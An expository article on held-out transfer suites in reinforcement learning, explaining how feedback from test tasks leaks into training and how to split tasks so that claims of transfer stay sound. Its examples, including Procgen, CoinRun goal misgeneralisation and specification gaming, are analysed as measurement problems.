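# Using held-out transfer tasks as a training signal, and how they stop measuring transfer

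## What a transfer suite measures and how its results leak back

In machine learning, a transfer suite is a fixed set of tasks that researchers keep out of training and use to test whether a system's learning carries over to new tasks. The idea comes from the held-out test sets of pattern recognition. Much of the work on transfer suites concerns reinforcement learning, where a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's *policy*.

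Many of the experiments use simple video games. In CoinRun, which OpenAI built to measure transfer, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A *level* is one playable instance of such a game. CoinRun's levels come from a *generator*, a program that turns a random seed (a starting number) into a level. The same seed always gives the same level, and new seeds give a nearly endless supply. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) later introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, the first of which is CoinRun.

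By convention, researchers divide their tasks into a training set, on which the agent learns, a validation set, on which they compare versions and pick settings, and a test set, which gives the final estimate. Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt this split. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced CoinRun, criticized the continued practice of scoring agents on the environments they had trained on, which amounts to testing on the training set. In Procgen's usual protocol, the agent trains on 500 levels of a game (200 in the easy version) and is then tested on levels from the generator's full range. Agents overfit small training sets badly, and some need as many as 10,000 training levels before they do as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on.

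The *generalisation gap* is performance on training tasks minus performance on unseen tasks. It is useful but easy to misread. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. A test set that is easier than the training set will also hide a real failure to generalise. The survey recommends reporting test performance first, and the gap only alongside it.

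### Why transfer looks like the thing to reward

A designer may want to reward an agent for finding real structure in its environment, such as the fact that keys open doors, and not just for scoring well. Nobody can measure this directly, but transfer can serve as a proxy. An agent that has learned how keys work should cope with a new building, while a memorised regularity should fail once the situation changes.

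Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers then chose the sequence at random, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. Training scores alone had given what they call "an illusion of meaningful progress".

Researchers who design rewards for curiosity or discovery therefore often use transfer as evidence that the rewards work. *Causal Curiosity* (2020) describes a reward for actions that help an agent identify the hidden causes in its environment. For instance, agents learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight. Part of the evidence for the reward is how well the results carried over to later tasks.

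Some theory also supports the inference. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs close to optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The required set is large, since the proof uses every local intervention on the environment's variables (such as setting one to a value or shifting it) and every mixture of these interventions. The proof also covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, which excludes mazes and most games.

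Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that do act on their environment, provided they can observe it fully. Take an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ steps, with a success rate at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible. From its choices alone, an observer can recover the probability $P$ that a given action leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

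$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an even chance ($P = 0.5$), a flawless agent ($\delta = 0$) and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1.

Both proofs require the agent to be competent across a whole family of tasks or changes, regardless of how it became competent. A suite of 20 tasks is only a sample from such a family. Inferring competence across the family from success on those 20 is a statistical step, and it is safe only if the agent's success on them is typical of its success elsewhere. Feedback from the suite makes this inference less reliable, though the theorems still hold.

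Even a clean sample of tasks measures transfer only across the kinds of change it contains. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched automatically for a reward that would help agents learn, then tested the best one on a task not used in the search. It transferred, beating all three alternatives in the planned comparisons. Metoyer then added a free "reset" action, an exploit absent from the search, to one of the environments, and the agents' learning score there fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

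### When the test becomes the target

If transfer indicates structure, the obvious next step is to reward the agent for transferring, but that reward is open to specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define this in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. For language models, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function.

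Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. A transfer suite whose results feed into training therefore joins the specification, and training can exploit any gap in it, even if nobody cheats or tampers with anything. Many different policies can pass 20 given tasks, and only some of them would pass a twenty-first. While the suite stays outside training, an agent can pass it only by using what it learned elsewhere or by luck, so a pass is evidence of transfer. Once passing earns reward, training reinforces any policy that passes, and policies that rely on shortcuts specific to the suite are usually easier to find.

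Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, connects the same worry to Goodhart's law, the warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. The pressure can come from an algorithm or from people, and its strength varies enormously.

### Four routes back to the agent

*Feedback* here means any route by which transfer results influence the agent. The amount of information each of the four routes can carry is a reasonable first guide to the damage it can do.

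Weight updates leak the most information about the transfer tasks. If the agent plays those tasks during training, every step of every attempt can adjust its weights, and after enough attempts the weights can store a complete solution to each task. OpenAI's CoinRun agents played roughly two million episodes each, so an agent with only 100 training levels played each one about 20,000 times.

An *outer loop* is an optimiser that adjusts a learning rule, a reward or a prompt according to how well agents trained with it perform. If the optimiser uses transfer scores, it receives one for each candidate, perhaps thousands in all, and the rule, reward or prompt picks up information about the transfer tasks even though they never directly update the agent's weights. How much information it can hold depends on its size. Metoyer's search tuned only 12 numbers, which leaves little room for the details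 of particular tasks, but a long prompt could contain written solutions to all of them. When the tuned rule, reward or prompt works on the tasks used to tune it but fails on others, this is called *meta-overfitting*.

Selecting between candidates leaks even less information. If a team trains 64 agents without the transfer tasks, runs them all on the suite and keeps the best, the choice conveys at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. The best agent's score will still overstate how well it transfers, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. The size of that overstatement is the *selection bias*.

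Finally, results leak back through researchers' own design choices. A researcher reads the transfer score, changes the network or the reward, and tries again. With a language model, the change may be to the *harness*, the prompts, tools and control code around the model. A total out of 20 can take 21 values, so one look gives at most 4.4 bits, or one bit if the researcher notes only "better" or "worse". But the information accumulates over repeated looks, which often go unrecorded. Hardt and Recht (2021) observe in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that the $k$-th model in such a series can incorporate at least $k-1$ bits about how its predecessors did. Consulting the same test repeatedly, with earlier results shaping later candidates, is called *adaptive reuse*. Duda and Hart, in a 1973 textbook that Hardt and Recht quote, called it "training on the testing data" and warned that it often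 escapes notice until someone collects new test samples. The harm on popular image benchmarks has been milder than the worst case allows, though.

This ordering is a rule of thumb. A researcher who watches a replay of every failed task and writes a fix for each passes far more information about the tasks to the agent than any total score would, and more than selecting among 64 candidates does.

### Twenty mazes with the exit to the north

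What the agent learns through these routes can be wrong in two different ways, which an invented example helps distinguish. A team trains agents in mazes with exits on all sides and holds back 20 transfer mazes. By mistake, the generator for the transfer mazes puts every exit on the north wall. The team then starts rewarding its agents for solving those 20 mazes.

One agent memorises routes through 20 mazes, recognising each maze from the opening view and replaying the right turns. Another learns to go north, working round obstacles until it reaches the north wall, then following the wall to the exit. Both solve all 20 mazes, and so would a third agent that looks for the exit.

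| Agent | The 20 transfer mazes | New mazes, same generator | New mazes, exits on other walls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorises 20 routes | solves | fails | fails |
| Goes north | solves | solves | fails |
| Looks for the exit | solves | solves | solves |

The memoriser shows *instance overfitting*, meaning it has fitted the particular tasks it met and fails new draws from the same generator. A handful of fresh seeds exposes this. The north-seeker shows *generator overfitting*, a fit to the regularities of one generator. It would pass a thousand fresh seeds, because every new maze also has its exit on the north wall, but it fails a maze with its exit on the south wall. The memoriser fails that maze too, so a team needs both tests to tell which kind of overfitting a model has.

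North-seeking has a close counterpart in real agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered Procgen's maze game so that the cheese, the agent's goal, was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agents ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. In CoinRun, agents ran to the end of the level and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere. The training levels varied in layout, but this didn't help because the goal's position never varied. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. These agents learned the shortcut from their training levels rather than from a transfer suite, but a suite that feeds back into training is effectively a set of training levels.

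*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction exact by calling a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the shortcut goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level gives no signal against the shortcut, and testing on it cannot reveal the shortcut. All 20 mazes are non-distinguishing, as is every other maze their generator can produce. Including a few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out the shortcut. If one training maze in 100 has its exit elsewhere, and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score (on a scale from 0 to 1), a policy that goes north everywhere can count as fully trained. The paper's theorem proves that this can happen, but whether it does depends on which policies the training algorithm tends to find.

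Kirk and colleagues similarly argue that the common practice of training on a generator's whole range apart from a few held-out seeds tests little beyond whether the agent has avoided memorising. They recommend generators that let the researcher set the factors of variation, such as exit position, directly.

Training on a transfer suite encourages different faults from using it only to select agents. Suppose each of the 20 mazes needs 15 two-way turnings. Memorising all the routes then takes about 300 bits. Weight updates can easily supply that much, but a choice among 64 candidates supplies at most six bits. The rule "go north" takes only two bits, since it picks one direction out of four. If a few of the 64 agents happen to lean north, selection will favour them. This count is crude, and selection can also favour an agent that was merely lucky on those 20 mazes. Still, a team that has used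 its suite only to select agents should probably worry about a bias toward north before it worries about memorised routes.

But whether going north is a fault depends on what we claim about the agent. If every maze it will meet has its exit on the north wall, going north is a good policy.

### The decisions, in order

The user of a suite therefore has to begin with the claim. The later decisions depend on the earlier ones, and the third is nearly irreversible, because tasks that have already shaped the agent can't serve as an untouched test.

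1. Decide what a high score should establish: success on new levels from the same generator, or success on tasks from elsewhere.
2. Choose what to hold out. A claim that reaches beyond the generator needs tasks on which the likely shortcuts and the intended behaviour come apart, such as mazes with exits on every wall.
3. Divide the held-out tasks before any agent runs on them. One part is the *feedback suite*, whose results may influence training or selection. The other is the *sealed test*, whose results influence nothing and which the team reads once, at the end.
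4. Decide which of the four routes to open on the feedback suite, and how much comes back each time: a pass or fail, a total, a score for each task, or full replays. Keep a log of every look, including the informal ones.
5. Fix in advance which fresh tasks will check the feedback score, and how large a drop on them would count against it. Include both new seeds and a changed generator.
6. Set the condition for replacing the suite while there is still no favourable score to protect.

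## Choosing what to hold out

A team can hold out new seeds from its training generator, levels made with changed settings or artwork, whole games, or tasks that other people made. Success on each supports a broader claim than success on the one before, but failure is also harder to interpret because more has changed at once.

### New seeds

Success on new seeds supports the claim that the agent can play the levels this generator makes and hasn't just memorised its training levels. The test takes almost no extra work, because randomly chosen levels rarely repeat the training ones. Each Procgen game has $2^{32}$ possible levels, as someone noted in a reply to the forum thread *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?* If an agent trains on 200 levels and then plays 1,000 random ones, the chance that any of them is a training level is about 1 in 20,000.

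The number of training levels strongly affects how well agents score. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a Procgen competition at NeurIPS 2020. The organisers ran the training code each team submitted and scored the resulting agents on random levels, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. The winning team averaged 0.77 with unlimited training levels and 0.61 with only 200 per game. The organisers' baseline fell from 0.37 to 0.20. One team ranked seventh with unlimited levels but second with 200.

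When a level generator accepts only a seed, the number of training levels is the only thing a researcher can choose. Kirk and colleagues argue that this makes the test imprecise. Each seed sets the layout, artwork and enemy positions together, so an average over random seeds mixes their effects. An agent that fails 30% of new levels might be struggling with unfamiliar backgrounds or with longer jumps, and the score would be the same either way. To find out which, someone has to label the generated levels or take apart the generator's code. Kirk and colleagues still want held-out seeds to be the standard protocol throughout reinforcement learning, because the older habit was to hold out nothing.

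The more serious limit is that new seeds cannot test anything the generator keeps constant.

### Changed settings and artwork

CoinRun's generator varies the layout and obstacles, but OpenAI designed it to start the agent at the far left of every level and put the coin at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward on every level it can generate, so testing on more held-out seeds can't show which one an agent learned.

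Langosco and colleagues' agents, which ran past the relocated coin, had trained on 100,000 of these levels. The coin had always been next to the end wall in training, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

Counting coins alone would have made this look like a partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. But the coin often lies on the route to the right-hand end, and the paper's baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did not seek out coins, and the paper suggests that the agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

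Distinguishing 59% from 55.5% with any confidence would take roughly 1,500 random levels per agent. A better suite would hold out levels where going right misses the coin. The shortcut should score close to zero on those levels, so 20 of them would be plenty.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement, and larger shares helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread across only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The maze game needed more variation than CoinRun did. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around its usual corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

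After this repair, however, success on random-coin levels no longer shows transfer to new coin positions, because 2% of the training levels also have randomly placed coins. Langosco and colleagues note that this was the only experiment in which their agents saw the test environment during training.

Other constants are easier to overlook than the coin's position. In another of their games, agents collect keys and earn reward by opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the ratio, and the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

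The adjustable generators that Kirk and colleagues recommend also let the researcher choose how far the test is from training. In their example, an agent trains in some environments where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in others where gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way, while a test with friction at 0.2 uses a value outside the training range. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning methods to handle entirely unseen values, so a failure there may only show that the test was very hard.

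Artwork is usually the easiest factor to change. The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* (OOD means "out of distribution") modifies Procgen so that researchers can withhold a chosen fraction of the player sprites, enemy sprites, backgrounds or platform difficulties. For ordered quantities such as difficulty, they can withhold the top of the range or a band in the middle. Fourteen of the 16 games support at least one of these options. The benchmark's documentation says that methods which help on new seeds often fail under even small shifts of this kind, but gives no supporting results.

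*Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a simpler design, testing the agent separately on its training levels with new backgrounds and on new levels with the training backgrounds. If the agent passes only one test, the researcher can tell whether it has trouble with new backgrounds or new levels.

Neither design would have revealed the CoinRun agents' failure, because neither moves the coin. Holding out sprites supports only a claim about transfer to new sprites. So the settings to change are those that shouldn't matter if the claim being tested is true, especially any that a policy could rely on instead of learning the task.

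Changing the artwork can also make it unclear what counts as a pass. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and the training levels were consistent with both. A team should write down the right answer before running such a test.

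### Whole unseen games

"It works on games it has never seen" can mean that a learning method works when someone applies it to a new game, or that an already trained agent can play a new game, and these two claims need different tests.

The NeurIPS competition tested learning methods. Besides the 16 public Procgen games, the organisers built four that the competitors never saw (Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone). They used the submitted code to train a new agent from scratch on each hidden game, then scored it. A good score showed that the training method was not specific to the public games, but the competition did not test whether an agent that had mastered CoinRun could play Hovercraft.

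Even as a test of recipes, the hidden games were weakened by feedback from the leaderboard. In the second round, half the leaderboard score came from six public games and half from the four hidden ones. Competitors couldn't play the hidden games, but they could submit code and see the result, and the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions over the whole competition. Blake Wulfe, whose team won, says in *NeurIPS 2020 Procgen Competition* that the leaderboard leaked information about performance on the hidden games. In a few cases the best training settings differed between the public and hidden games, and Wulfe chose the ones that worked best on the hidden games. This was sensible, since each hidden game carried more weight, but it meant the hidden games were being used as a feedback suite.

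The disagreements over settings in Wulfe's account suggest that tuning on one set of games carries over imperfectly to another. Using much shorter stretches of play in each training batch helped a great deal on Safezone in particular. Almost every trick Wulfe designed for a single game worsened results on the others, which is a good argument for scoring methods on many games at once.

The final ranking is harder to read. Wulfe's team stood seventh on the leaderboard but finished first after the organisers added the ten public games that the leaderboard had left out. Wulfe suspects that some rivals had chosen their algorithms to suit the leaderboard's games. That is plausible, but it is one competitor's guess, and each team's final score was the best of three runs, so luck may have played a part. In any case, the games that reshuffled the order were public ones. According to Mohanty and colleagues,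 the final score was a plain average over all 20 games, so the ranking doesn't isolate performance on the hidden four. (Wulfe remembers the hidden games counting for half.)

Testing a trained agent on new games is much more demanding. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, trained one agent on recorded play from 12 Procgen games and held out the other four. The agent stores its own attempts at a task and looks up relevant ones as it plays. The researchers hoped it would improve at a new task over successive attempts without any change to its weights. They tested it on the training games, with both familiar and new seeds, and on the four unseen games.

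Schmied and colleagues' agent had higher average scores than the comparison methods in all three settings. But the study was testing whether agents improve over successive attempts, and no method did so on new Procgen games. In a simple grid world where the agent must find an invisible goal, the same design did improve with practice on goal positions held out from training, and it came close to the best possible score on the smallest grid. Schmied and colleagues suggest that their agent may have trained on too few tasks for complex games.

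### Tasks that other people made

A set of unseen games can still reflect the habits of the people who built them. All 16 Procgen games use the same 15 actions and the same small square images. Wulfe's team used another shared feature when they penalised any action that left the screen image exactly unchanged, which discouraged the agent from wasting moves, such as walking into walls. Wulfe concedes that this arguably exploits a limitation of Procgen, since natural images almost never repeat exactly. Testing on a robot with a camera would expose this dependence, but testing on another four Procgen games probably would not.

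Tasks written by other people test for habits like these. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using four games that already had five human-made levels each. They studied those levels and wrote a generator for each game, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. At high difficulty, a generator could produce around $10^{24}$ levels. Some agents trained only at the highest difficulty. Others started with easy levels, and the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by the same amount after each loss.

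The table gives average scores, with percentages of the maximum possible score, for whichever kind of training did better on new generated levels of the highest difficulty.

| Game | New generated levels | Five human-made levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solarfox | 32.4 of 51.8 (63%) | 28.4 of 46.0 (62%) |
| Zelda | 4.5 of 6.9 (66%) | 2.4 of 8.4 (29%) |
| Boulderdash | 8.3 of 29.8 (28%) | 7.0 of 50.0 (14%) |
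| Frogs | 0.57 of 1 (57%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

In Solarfox, the agent did as well on the human-made levels as on the generated ones, though this result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents won 57% of new generated levels and none of the human-made ones. The Solarfox and Frogs agents would have scored about equally on seed-based tests.

Justesen and colleagues looked for an explanation by mapping 1,000 generated levels of each game alongside the human-made ones. In Boulderdash, all five human-made levels lay far from anything the generator had produced. One of the Frogs levels has a river on the starting row, which the Frogs generator never makes. But the other four Frogs levels lay close to a cluster of generated ones, and the agents failed those too, despite having trained on the generator's output. The reasons remain unclear.

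In Zelda, some agents trained only on four of the five human-made levels, and they averaged 1.91 points out of a possible 8 on the fifth. The best agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels averaged 0.96. Both scores are poor, and a single test level is thin evidence, but here training on four human-made levels worked better than training on unlimited generated ones.

The study used one generator per game, so it doesn't show how agents do when they move between generators written by different people. It does show that agents can do badly on levels of a different difficulty, even easier ones. After 60 million steps of training on only the hardest Zelda levels, agents scored 3.56 on new levels of that difficulty but 0.27 on medium ones, which is worse than random play (0.38). Another 40 million steps raised the medium score to 3.05.

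### Splitting the tasks three ways

Suppose the team from the maze example wants to claim that its agents can find the exit of a maze, whoever designed it. The team has its own maze generator and 60 mazes from six outside designers, ten from each. If it shuffles the 60 mazes and puts half in the feedback suite and half in the sealed test, nearly every designer will have mazes in both. If one designer always puts the exit at the end of the longest corridor, an agent can learn from the feedback suite to look there, and score higher on the sealed test as a result.

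The team should divide the designers instead:

| Set | Mazes | What the results may influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training tasks | any number from the team's own generator | the agent's weights |
| Feedback suite | seven each by designers A, B and C | training or selection |
| Sealed test, familiar designers | the other three each by A, B and C | nothing |
| Sealed test, new designers | ten each by D, E and F | nothing |

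In general, the sealed test should differ from the feedback suite in the broadest way the claim covers. Here, that means the two should have different designers. For a claim about coin positions in CoinRun, the feedback suite might place coins in the right half of the level and the sealed test might place them in the left half. For a claim about new games, the two sets need different games. If the team claims only that its agents can solve mazes from its own generator, new seeds are enough, and failure on an outsider's maze wouldn't count against the claim.

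The nine sealed mazes by familiar designers help to identify why an agent fails. If it does well on the feedback suite and badly on these nine, it has probably fitted the particular mazes in the suite, or the team selected a lucky agent. If it does well on these nine and badly on the mazes by D, E and F, it may have learned the habits of A, B and C, or the new designers' mazes may be harder. Testing an agent that never received feedback from the suite can help to settle which, because harder mazes should lower its score too. Nine mazes will reveal only a large drop, since each one is worth 11 percentage points.

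The 30 mazes by new designers are also a smaller sample than they seem, because they come from only three people. If an agent solves every maze by D and E and none by F, its score of 67% is a poor guide to how it will do on mazes by a seventh designer. The team would learn more about how the agent handles new designers from ten designers with three mazes each. Likewise, four hidden games provide only four data points about new games, however many levels each one has.

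Some teams will have only one outside source, perhaps a single colleague willing to draw mazes. It is usually better to save those mazes for the final test and build the feedback suite from changed generator settings. The colleague's mazes would guide the agent better because they are closest to the real target, but using them as feedback would leave the team with nothing to test its claim on.

Finally, the team has to keep the scores private as well as the tasks. Developers can't train directly on private tasks, such as the private sets of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks or the hidden test datasets of DiscoGen, a generator of algorithm-discovery tasks. But the Procgen competitors tuned on Safezone without ever seeing its code, using only scores from a leaderboard.

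## Training directly on the transfer tasks

When a team adds its transfer tasks to training, the agent's score on them becomes a training score. The agent may still learn something general from them, depending largely on how many tasks there are. The best measurements of this come from experiments that were not about transfer suites, in which researchers trained agents on different numbers of game levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator.

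Applying those results to a transfer suite is an inference. The agents in these experiments started with no skills and trained on one set of levels, whereas a team would usually add its suite to a larger training set or use it to train an agent that can already play. Because the training and test levels came from the same generator, the experiments could detect overfitting to particular levels but not to the generator.

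### How many levels it takes

For each of Procgen's 16 games, Cobbe and colleagues made training sets ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels and trained agents on each set for 200 million time steps. In these runs, some agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

The 500 training levels in Procgen's usual protocol are too few for an agent to master a game. Cobbe and colleagues chose that number because it is near the point where agents begin to generalise at all. They also wanted to avoid the computing needed to test many training-set sizes, since a single run on one game takes about 24 hours of GPU time. The easy version, which has 200 levels, needs about an eighth as much computing. Both sizes suit a benchmark because they leave room for better methods to show an improvement.

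In earlier experiments, OpenAI researchers ran the same test on CoinRun and on RandomMazes, a game in which the agent sees only the part of the maze around it. The table gives the exact percentage of levels that agents solved after 256 million time steps.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
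| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | | |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | | |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | | | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

A CoinRun agent can do fairly well without seeing the screen. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on Procgen's version of the game with the screen blanked out, the agents still earned about half the maximum reward. This makes it less impressive that an agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved two thirds of new ones. A blind baseline like this is worth measuring before treating a middling score on new tasks as partial learning.

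The mazes needed about 16 times as many levels as CoinRun to bring the gap down to a point or two, although they look much simpler. OpenAI's researchers suggest that generalising is harder in the mazes because the agent has to remember where it has been. So a team can't judge how many examples of a task an agent will need from how simple the task looks.

The number also depends on the agent. The CoinRun figures above come from a fairly deep neural network. A simpler, three-layer network did equally well on new levels after training on 100 levels (66.8%), but reached only 78.4% after training on 4,000, compared with 95.9% for the deeper network. The shortage of levels seems to have held both networks back at 100 levels, but by 4,000 the simpler network was itself limiting performance.

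A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, shows why the training score is a poor guide to progress. The agent has to find several coins scattered across a large level. The table gives the average score per level.

| Training levels | Training levels | New levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

Increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 1,600 cut the training score by a quarter and quadrupled the score on new levels. A team that enlarged its suite this much and watched only the training score would think it had made the agent worse. Beyond 1,600 levels, both scores rose. OpenAI attributes this to large sets having enough easy levels to teach skills that the agent can use on harder ones.

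Teams that can't get more levels can make the existing ones harder to memorise. When agents trained on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, several standard remedies improved their scores on new levels, including penalising large weights and covering random patches of the screen with coloured blocks. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these. Combining three of the standard remedies gave only slightly better results than using one, so they may address much the same problem.

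### When the gap opens

The gap between training and test scores can't open until levels start to repeat, because until then every training level is new to the agent and the training score is effectively a test score. OpenAI's CoinRun agents played roughly two million episodes. An agent with 100 training levels has played each level once, on average, after 0.005% of the run, and an agent with 10,000 levels after 0.5%.

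These figures show only how soon memorising becomes possible. Both teams plotted scores during training, but neither gave a figure for when the gap appears, which probably varies a good deal between games. A team can find out when it appears for its own agent by testing on new levels at regular intervals during training. If the team uses those results to decide when to stop training, the new levels become part of the feedback suite and can't also serve as the final test.

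### Suites of 20, 200 and 10,000 tasks

Neither set of curves goes as low as twenty tasks. The closest evidence is Cobbe and colleagues' fixed-sequence experiment, in which agents looked competent but had learned almost nothing general. Every episode started on the same level and ended when the agent failed. The sequence had no set end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game, so they trained on about 20 levels.

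An agent that clears ten levels in a row has played all ten many times before, so the run doesn't show that it can cope with new situations. A suite of 20 tasks in random order might do somewhat better, because the agent would practise all the tasks equally instead of spending most of its time on the first few. But over two million episodes it would still play each one 100,000 times.

A very small suite can also fail to teach even its own tasks. In each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on only one especially hard level. After 200 million steps, the average score was zero in every game. Random play almost never reached the reward on these levels, so the agents had nothing to learn from, and they had no easier levels to build skills on.

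A team that trains on 20 tasks should therefore assume that a high score on them means memorisation, unless fresh tasks show otherwise.

An agent trained on 200 tasks will probably learn something general, but it is hard to predict how much. In the NeurIPS competition, the winning method scored about four fifths as high with 200 levels per game as with unlimited levels, while the organisers' baseline scored just over half as high. The winners' agents had clearly learned more than 200 sets of moves, but nobody could have worked out how much more from their scores on those 200 levels.

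With 10,000 tasks, memorisation is a minor problem in most of these games. CoinRun agents trained on 8,000 levels did about as well on new levels as on old ones. Maze agents still scored 12 points lower on new levels, even after training on 16,000.

A suite of 10,000 tasks will almost certainly come from a generator, because no one is likely to write that many by hand. If the generator puts every exit on the north wall, an agent trained on 10,000 mazes will learn to go north, just as it would from 20. It may even learn this more reliably, because memorising that many routes is impractical.

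This all assumes that the agent trains only on the suite. Suppose a team instead mixes 20 transfer tasks into 10,000 ordinary training levels and samples them all equally. Over two million episodes, the agent plays each task about 200 times, and the 20 tasks together make up 0.2% of its training. The agent has much less opportunity to memorise the tasks, but they can still be useful if they correct a flaw in the other levels. In the CoinRun goal experiment, for example, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference. The team may then be tempted to sample the 20 tasks more often to increase their effect, but this makes memorisation more likely again.

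Because the numbers vary so much by game and agent, a team with a few hundred tasks is better off measuring its own curve. It could train separate agents on 50, 100 and 200 tasks and test them all on the same fresh tasks, which must not come from the sealed test. If the score on the fresh tasks is still rising at 200, more tasks of the same kind should help. If it has levelled off far below the training score, the problem is more likely to be the agent or what the tasks have in common.

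### Choosing which levels to replay

So far the agent has drawn its training levels at random, with equal chances. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens when the training program favours some levels over others. They start from an existing theorem that limits the generalisation gap:

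$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2 I}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is the width of the range of possible scores. $I$ measures how much information the policy carries about the identity of each training level, summed over all the levels. It is large when the agent's behaviour depends on recognising particular levels and small when the agent applies the same general rule to every level.

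The limit depends on $I/N$, the average information per level. Adding levels helps only if the agent learns to recognise the new ones less thoroughly than the old ones. $I/N$ must be below 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit per level, to guarantee a gap of at most a tenth of the score range. Few trained agents are likely to meet this condition, so the formula is more useful for suggesting what to reduce than for predicting the size of a gap.

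One way to reduce $I$ is prioritised level replay, which chooses training levels by how well the agent predicts its reward. Many agents already predict, as they play, how much reward they will collect in the rest of the episode, and the training program can compare this with the result. Two levels can look identical at the start although one has a much harder jump further on. An agent can predict both results correctly only if it has learned to tell the levels apart, so very accurate predictions on a level are a sign that the agent has begun to recognise it. Prioritised level replay trains the agent less on those levels and more on levels where its predictions are poor.

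Garcin and colleagues compared this method with equal sampling on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels each. It raised scores slightly on the training levels and more on new levels, so the gap between them shrank. They also tried favouring the levels that were hardest to identify from the agent's internal state. That narrowed the gap further, but the agent played so much worse that its scores on new levels also dropped. Even the better method can leave a substantial gap, because it has only 200 training levels.

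Favouring poorly predicted levels is different from favouring difficult ones. If an agent always scores zero on a level, its prediction of zero will be accurate, and the method will rarely choose that level. Choosing levels by difficulty is also risky. Justesen and colleagues' Zelda agents, which trained for 60 million steps on only the hardest levels, did worse than random play on medium ones.

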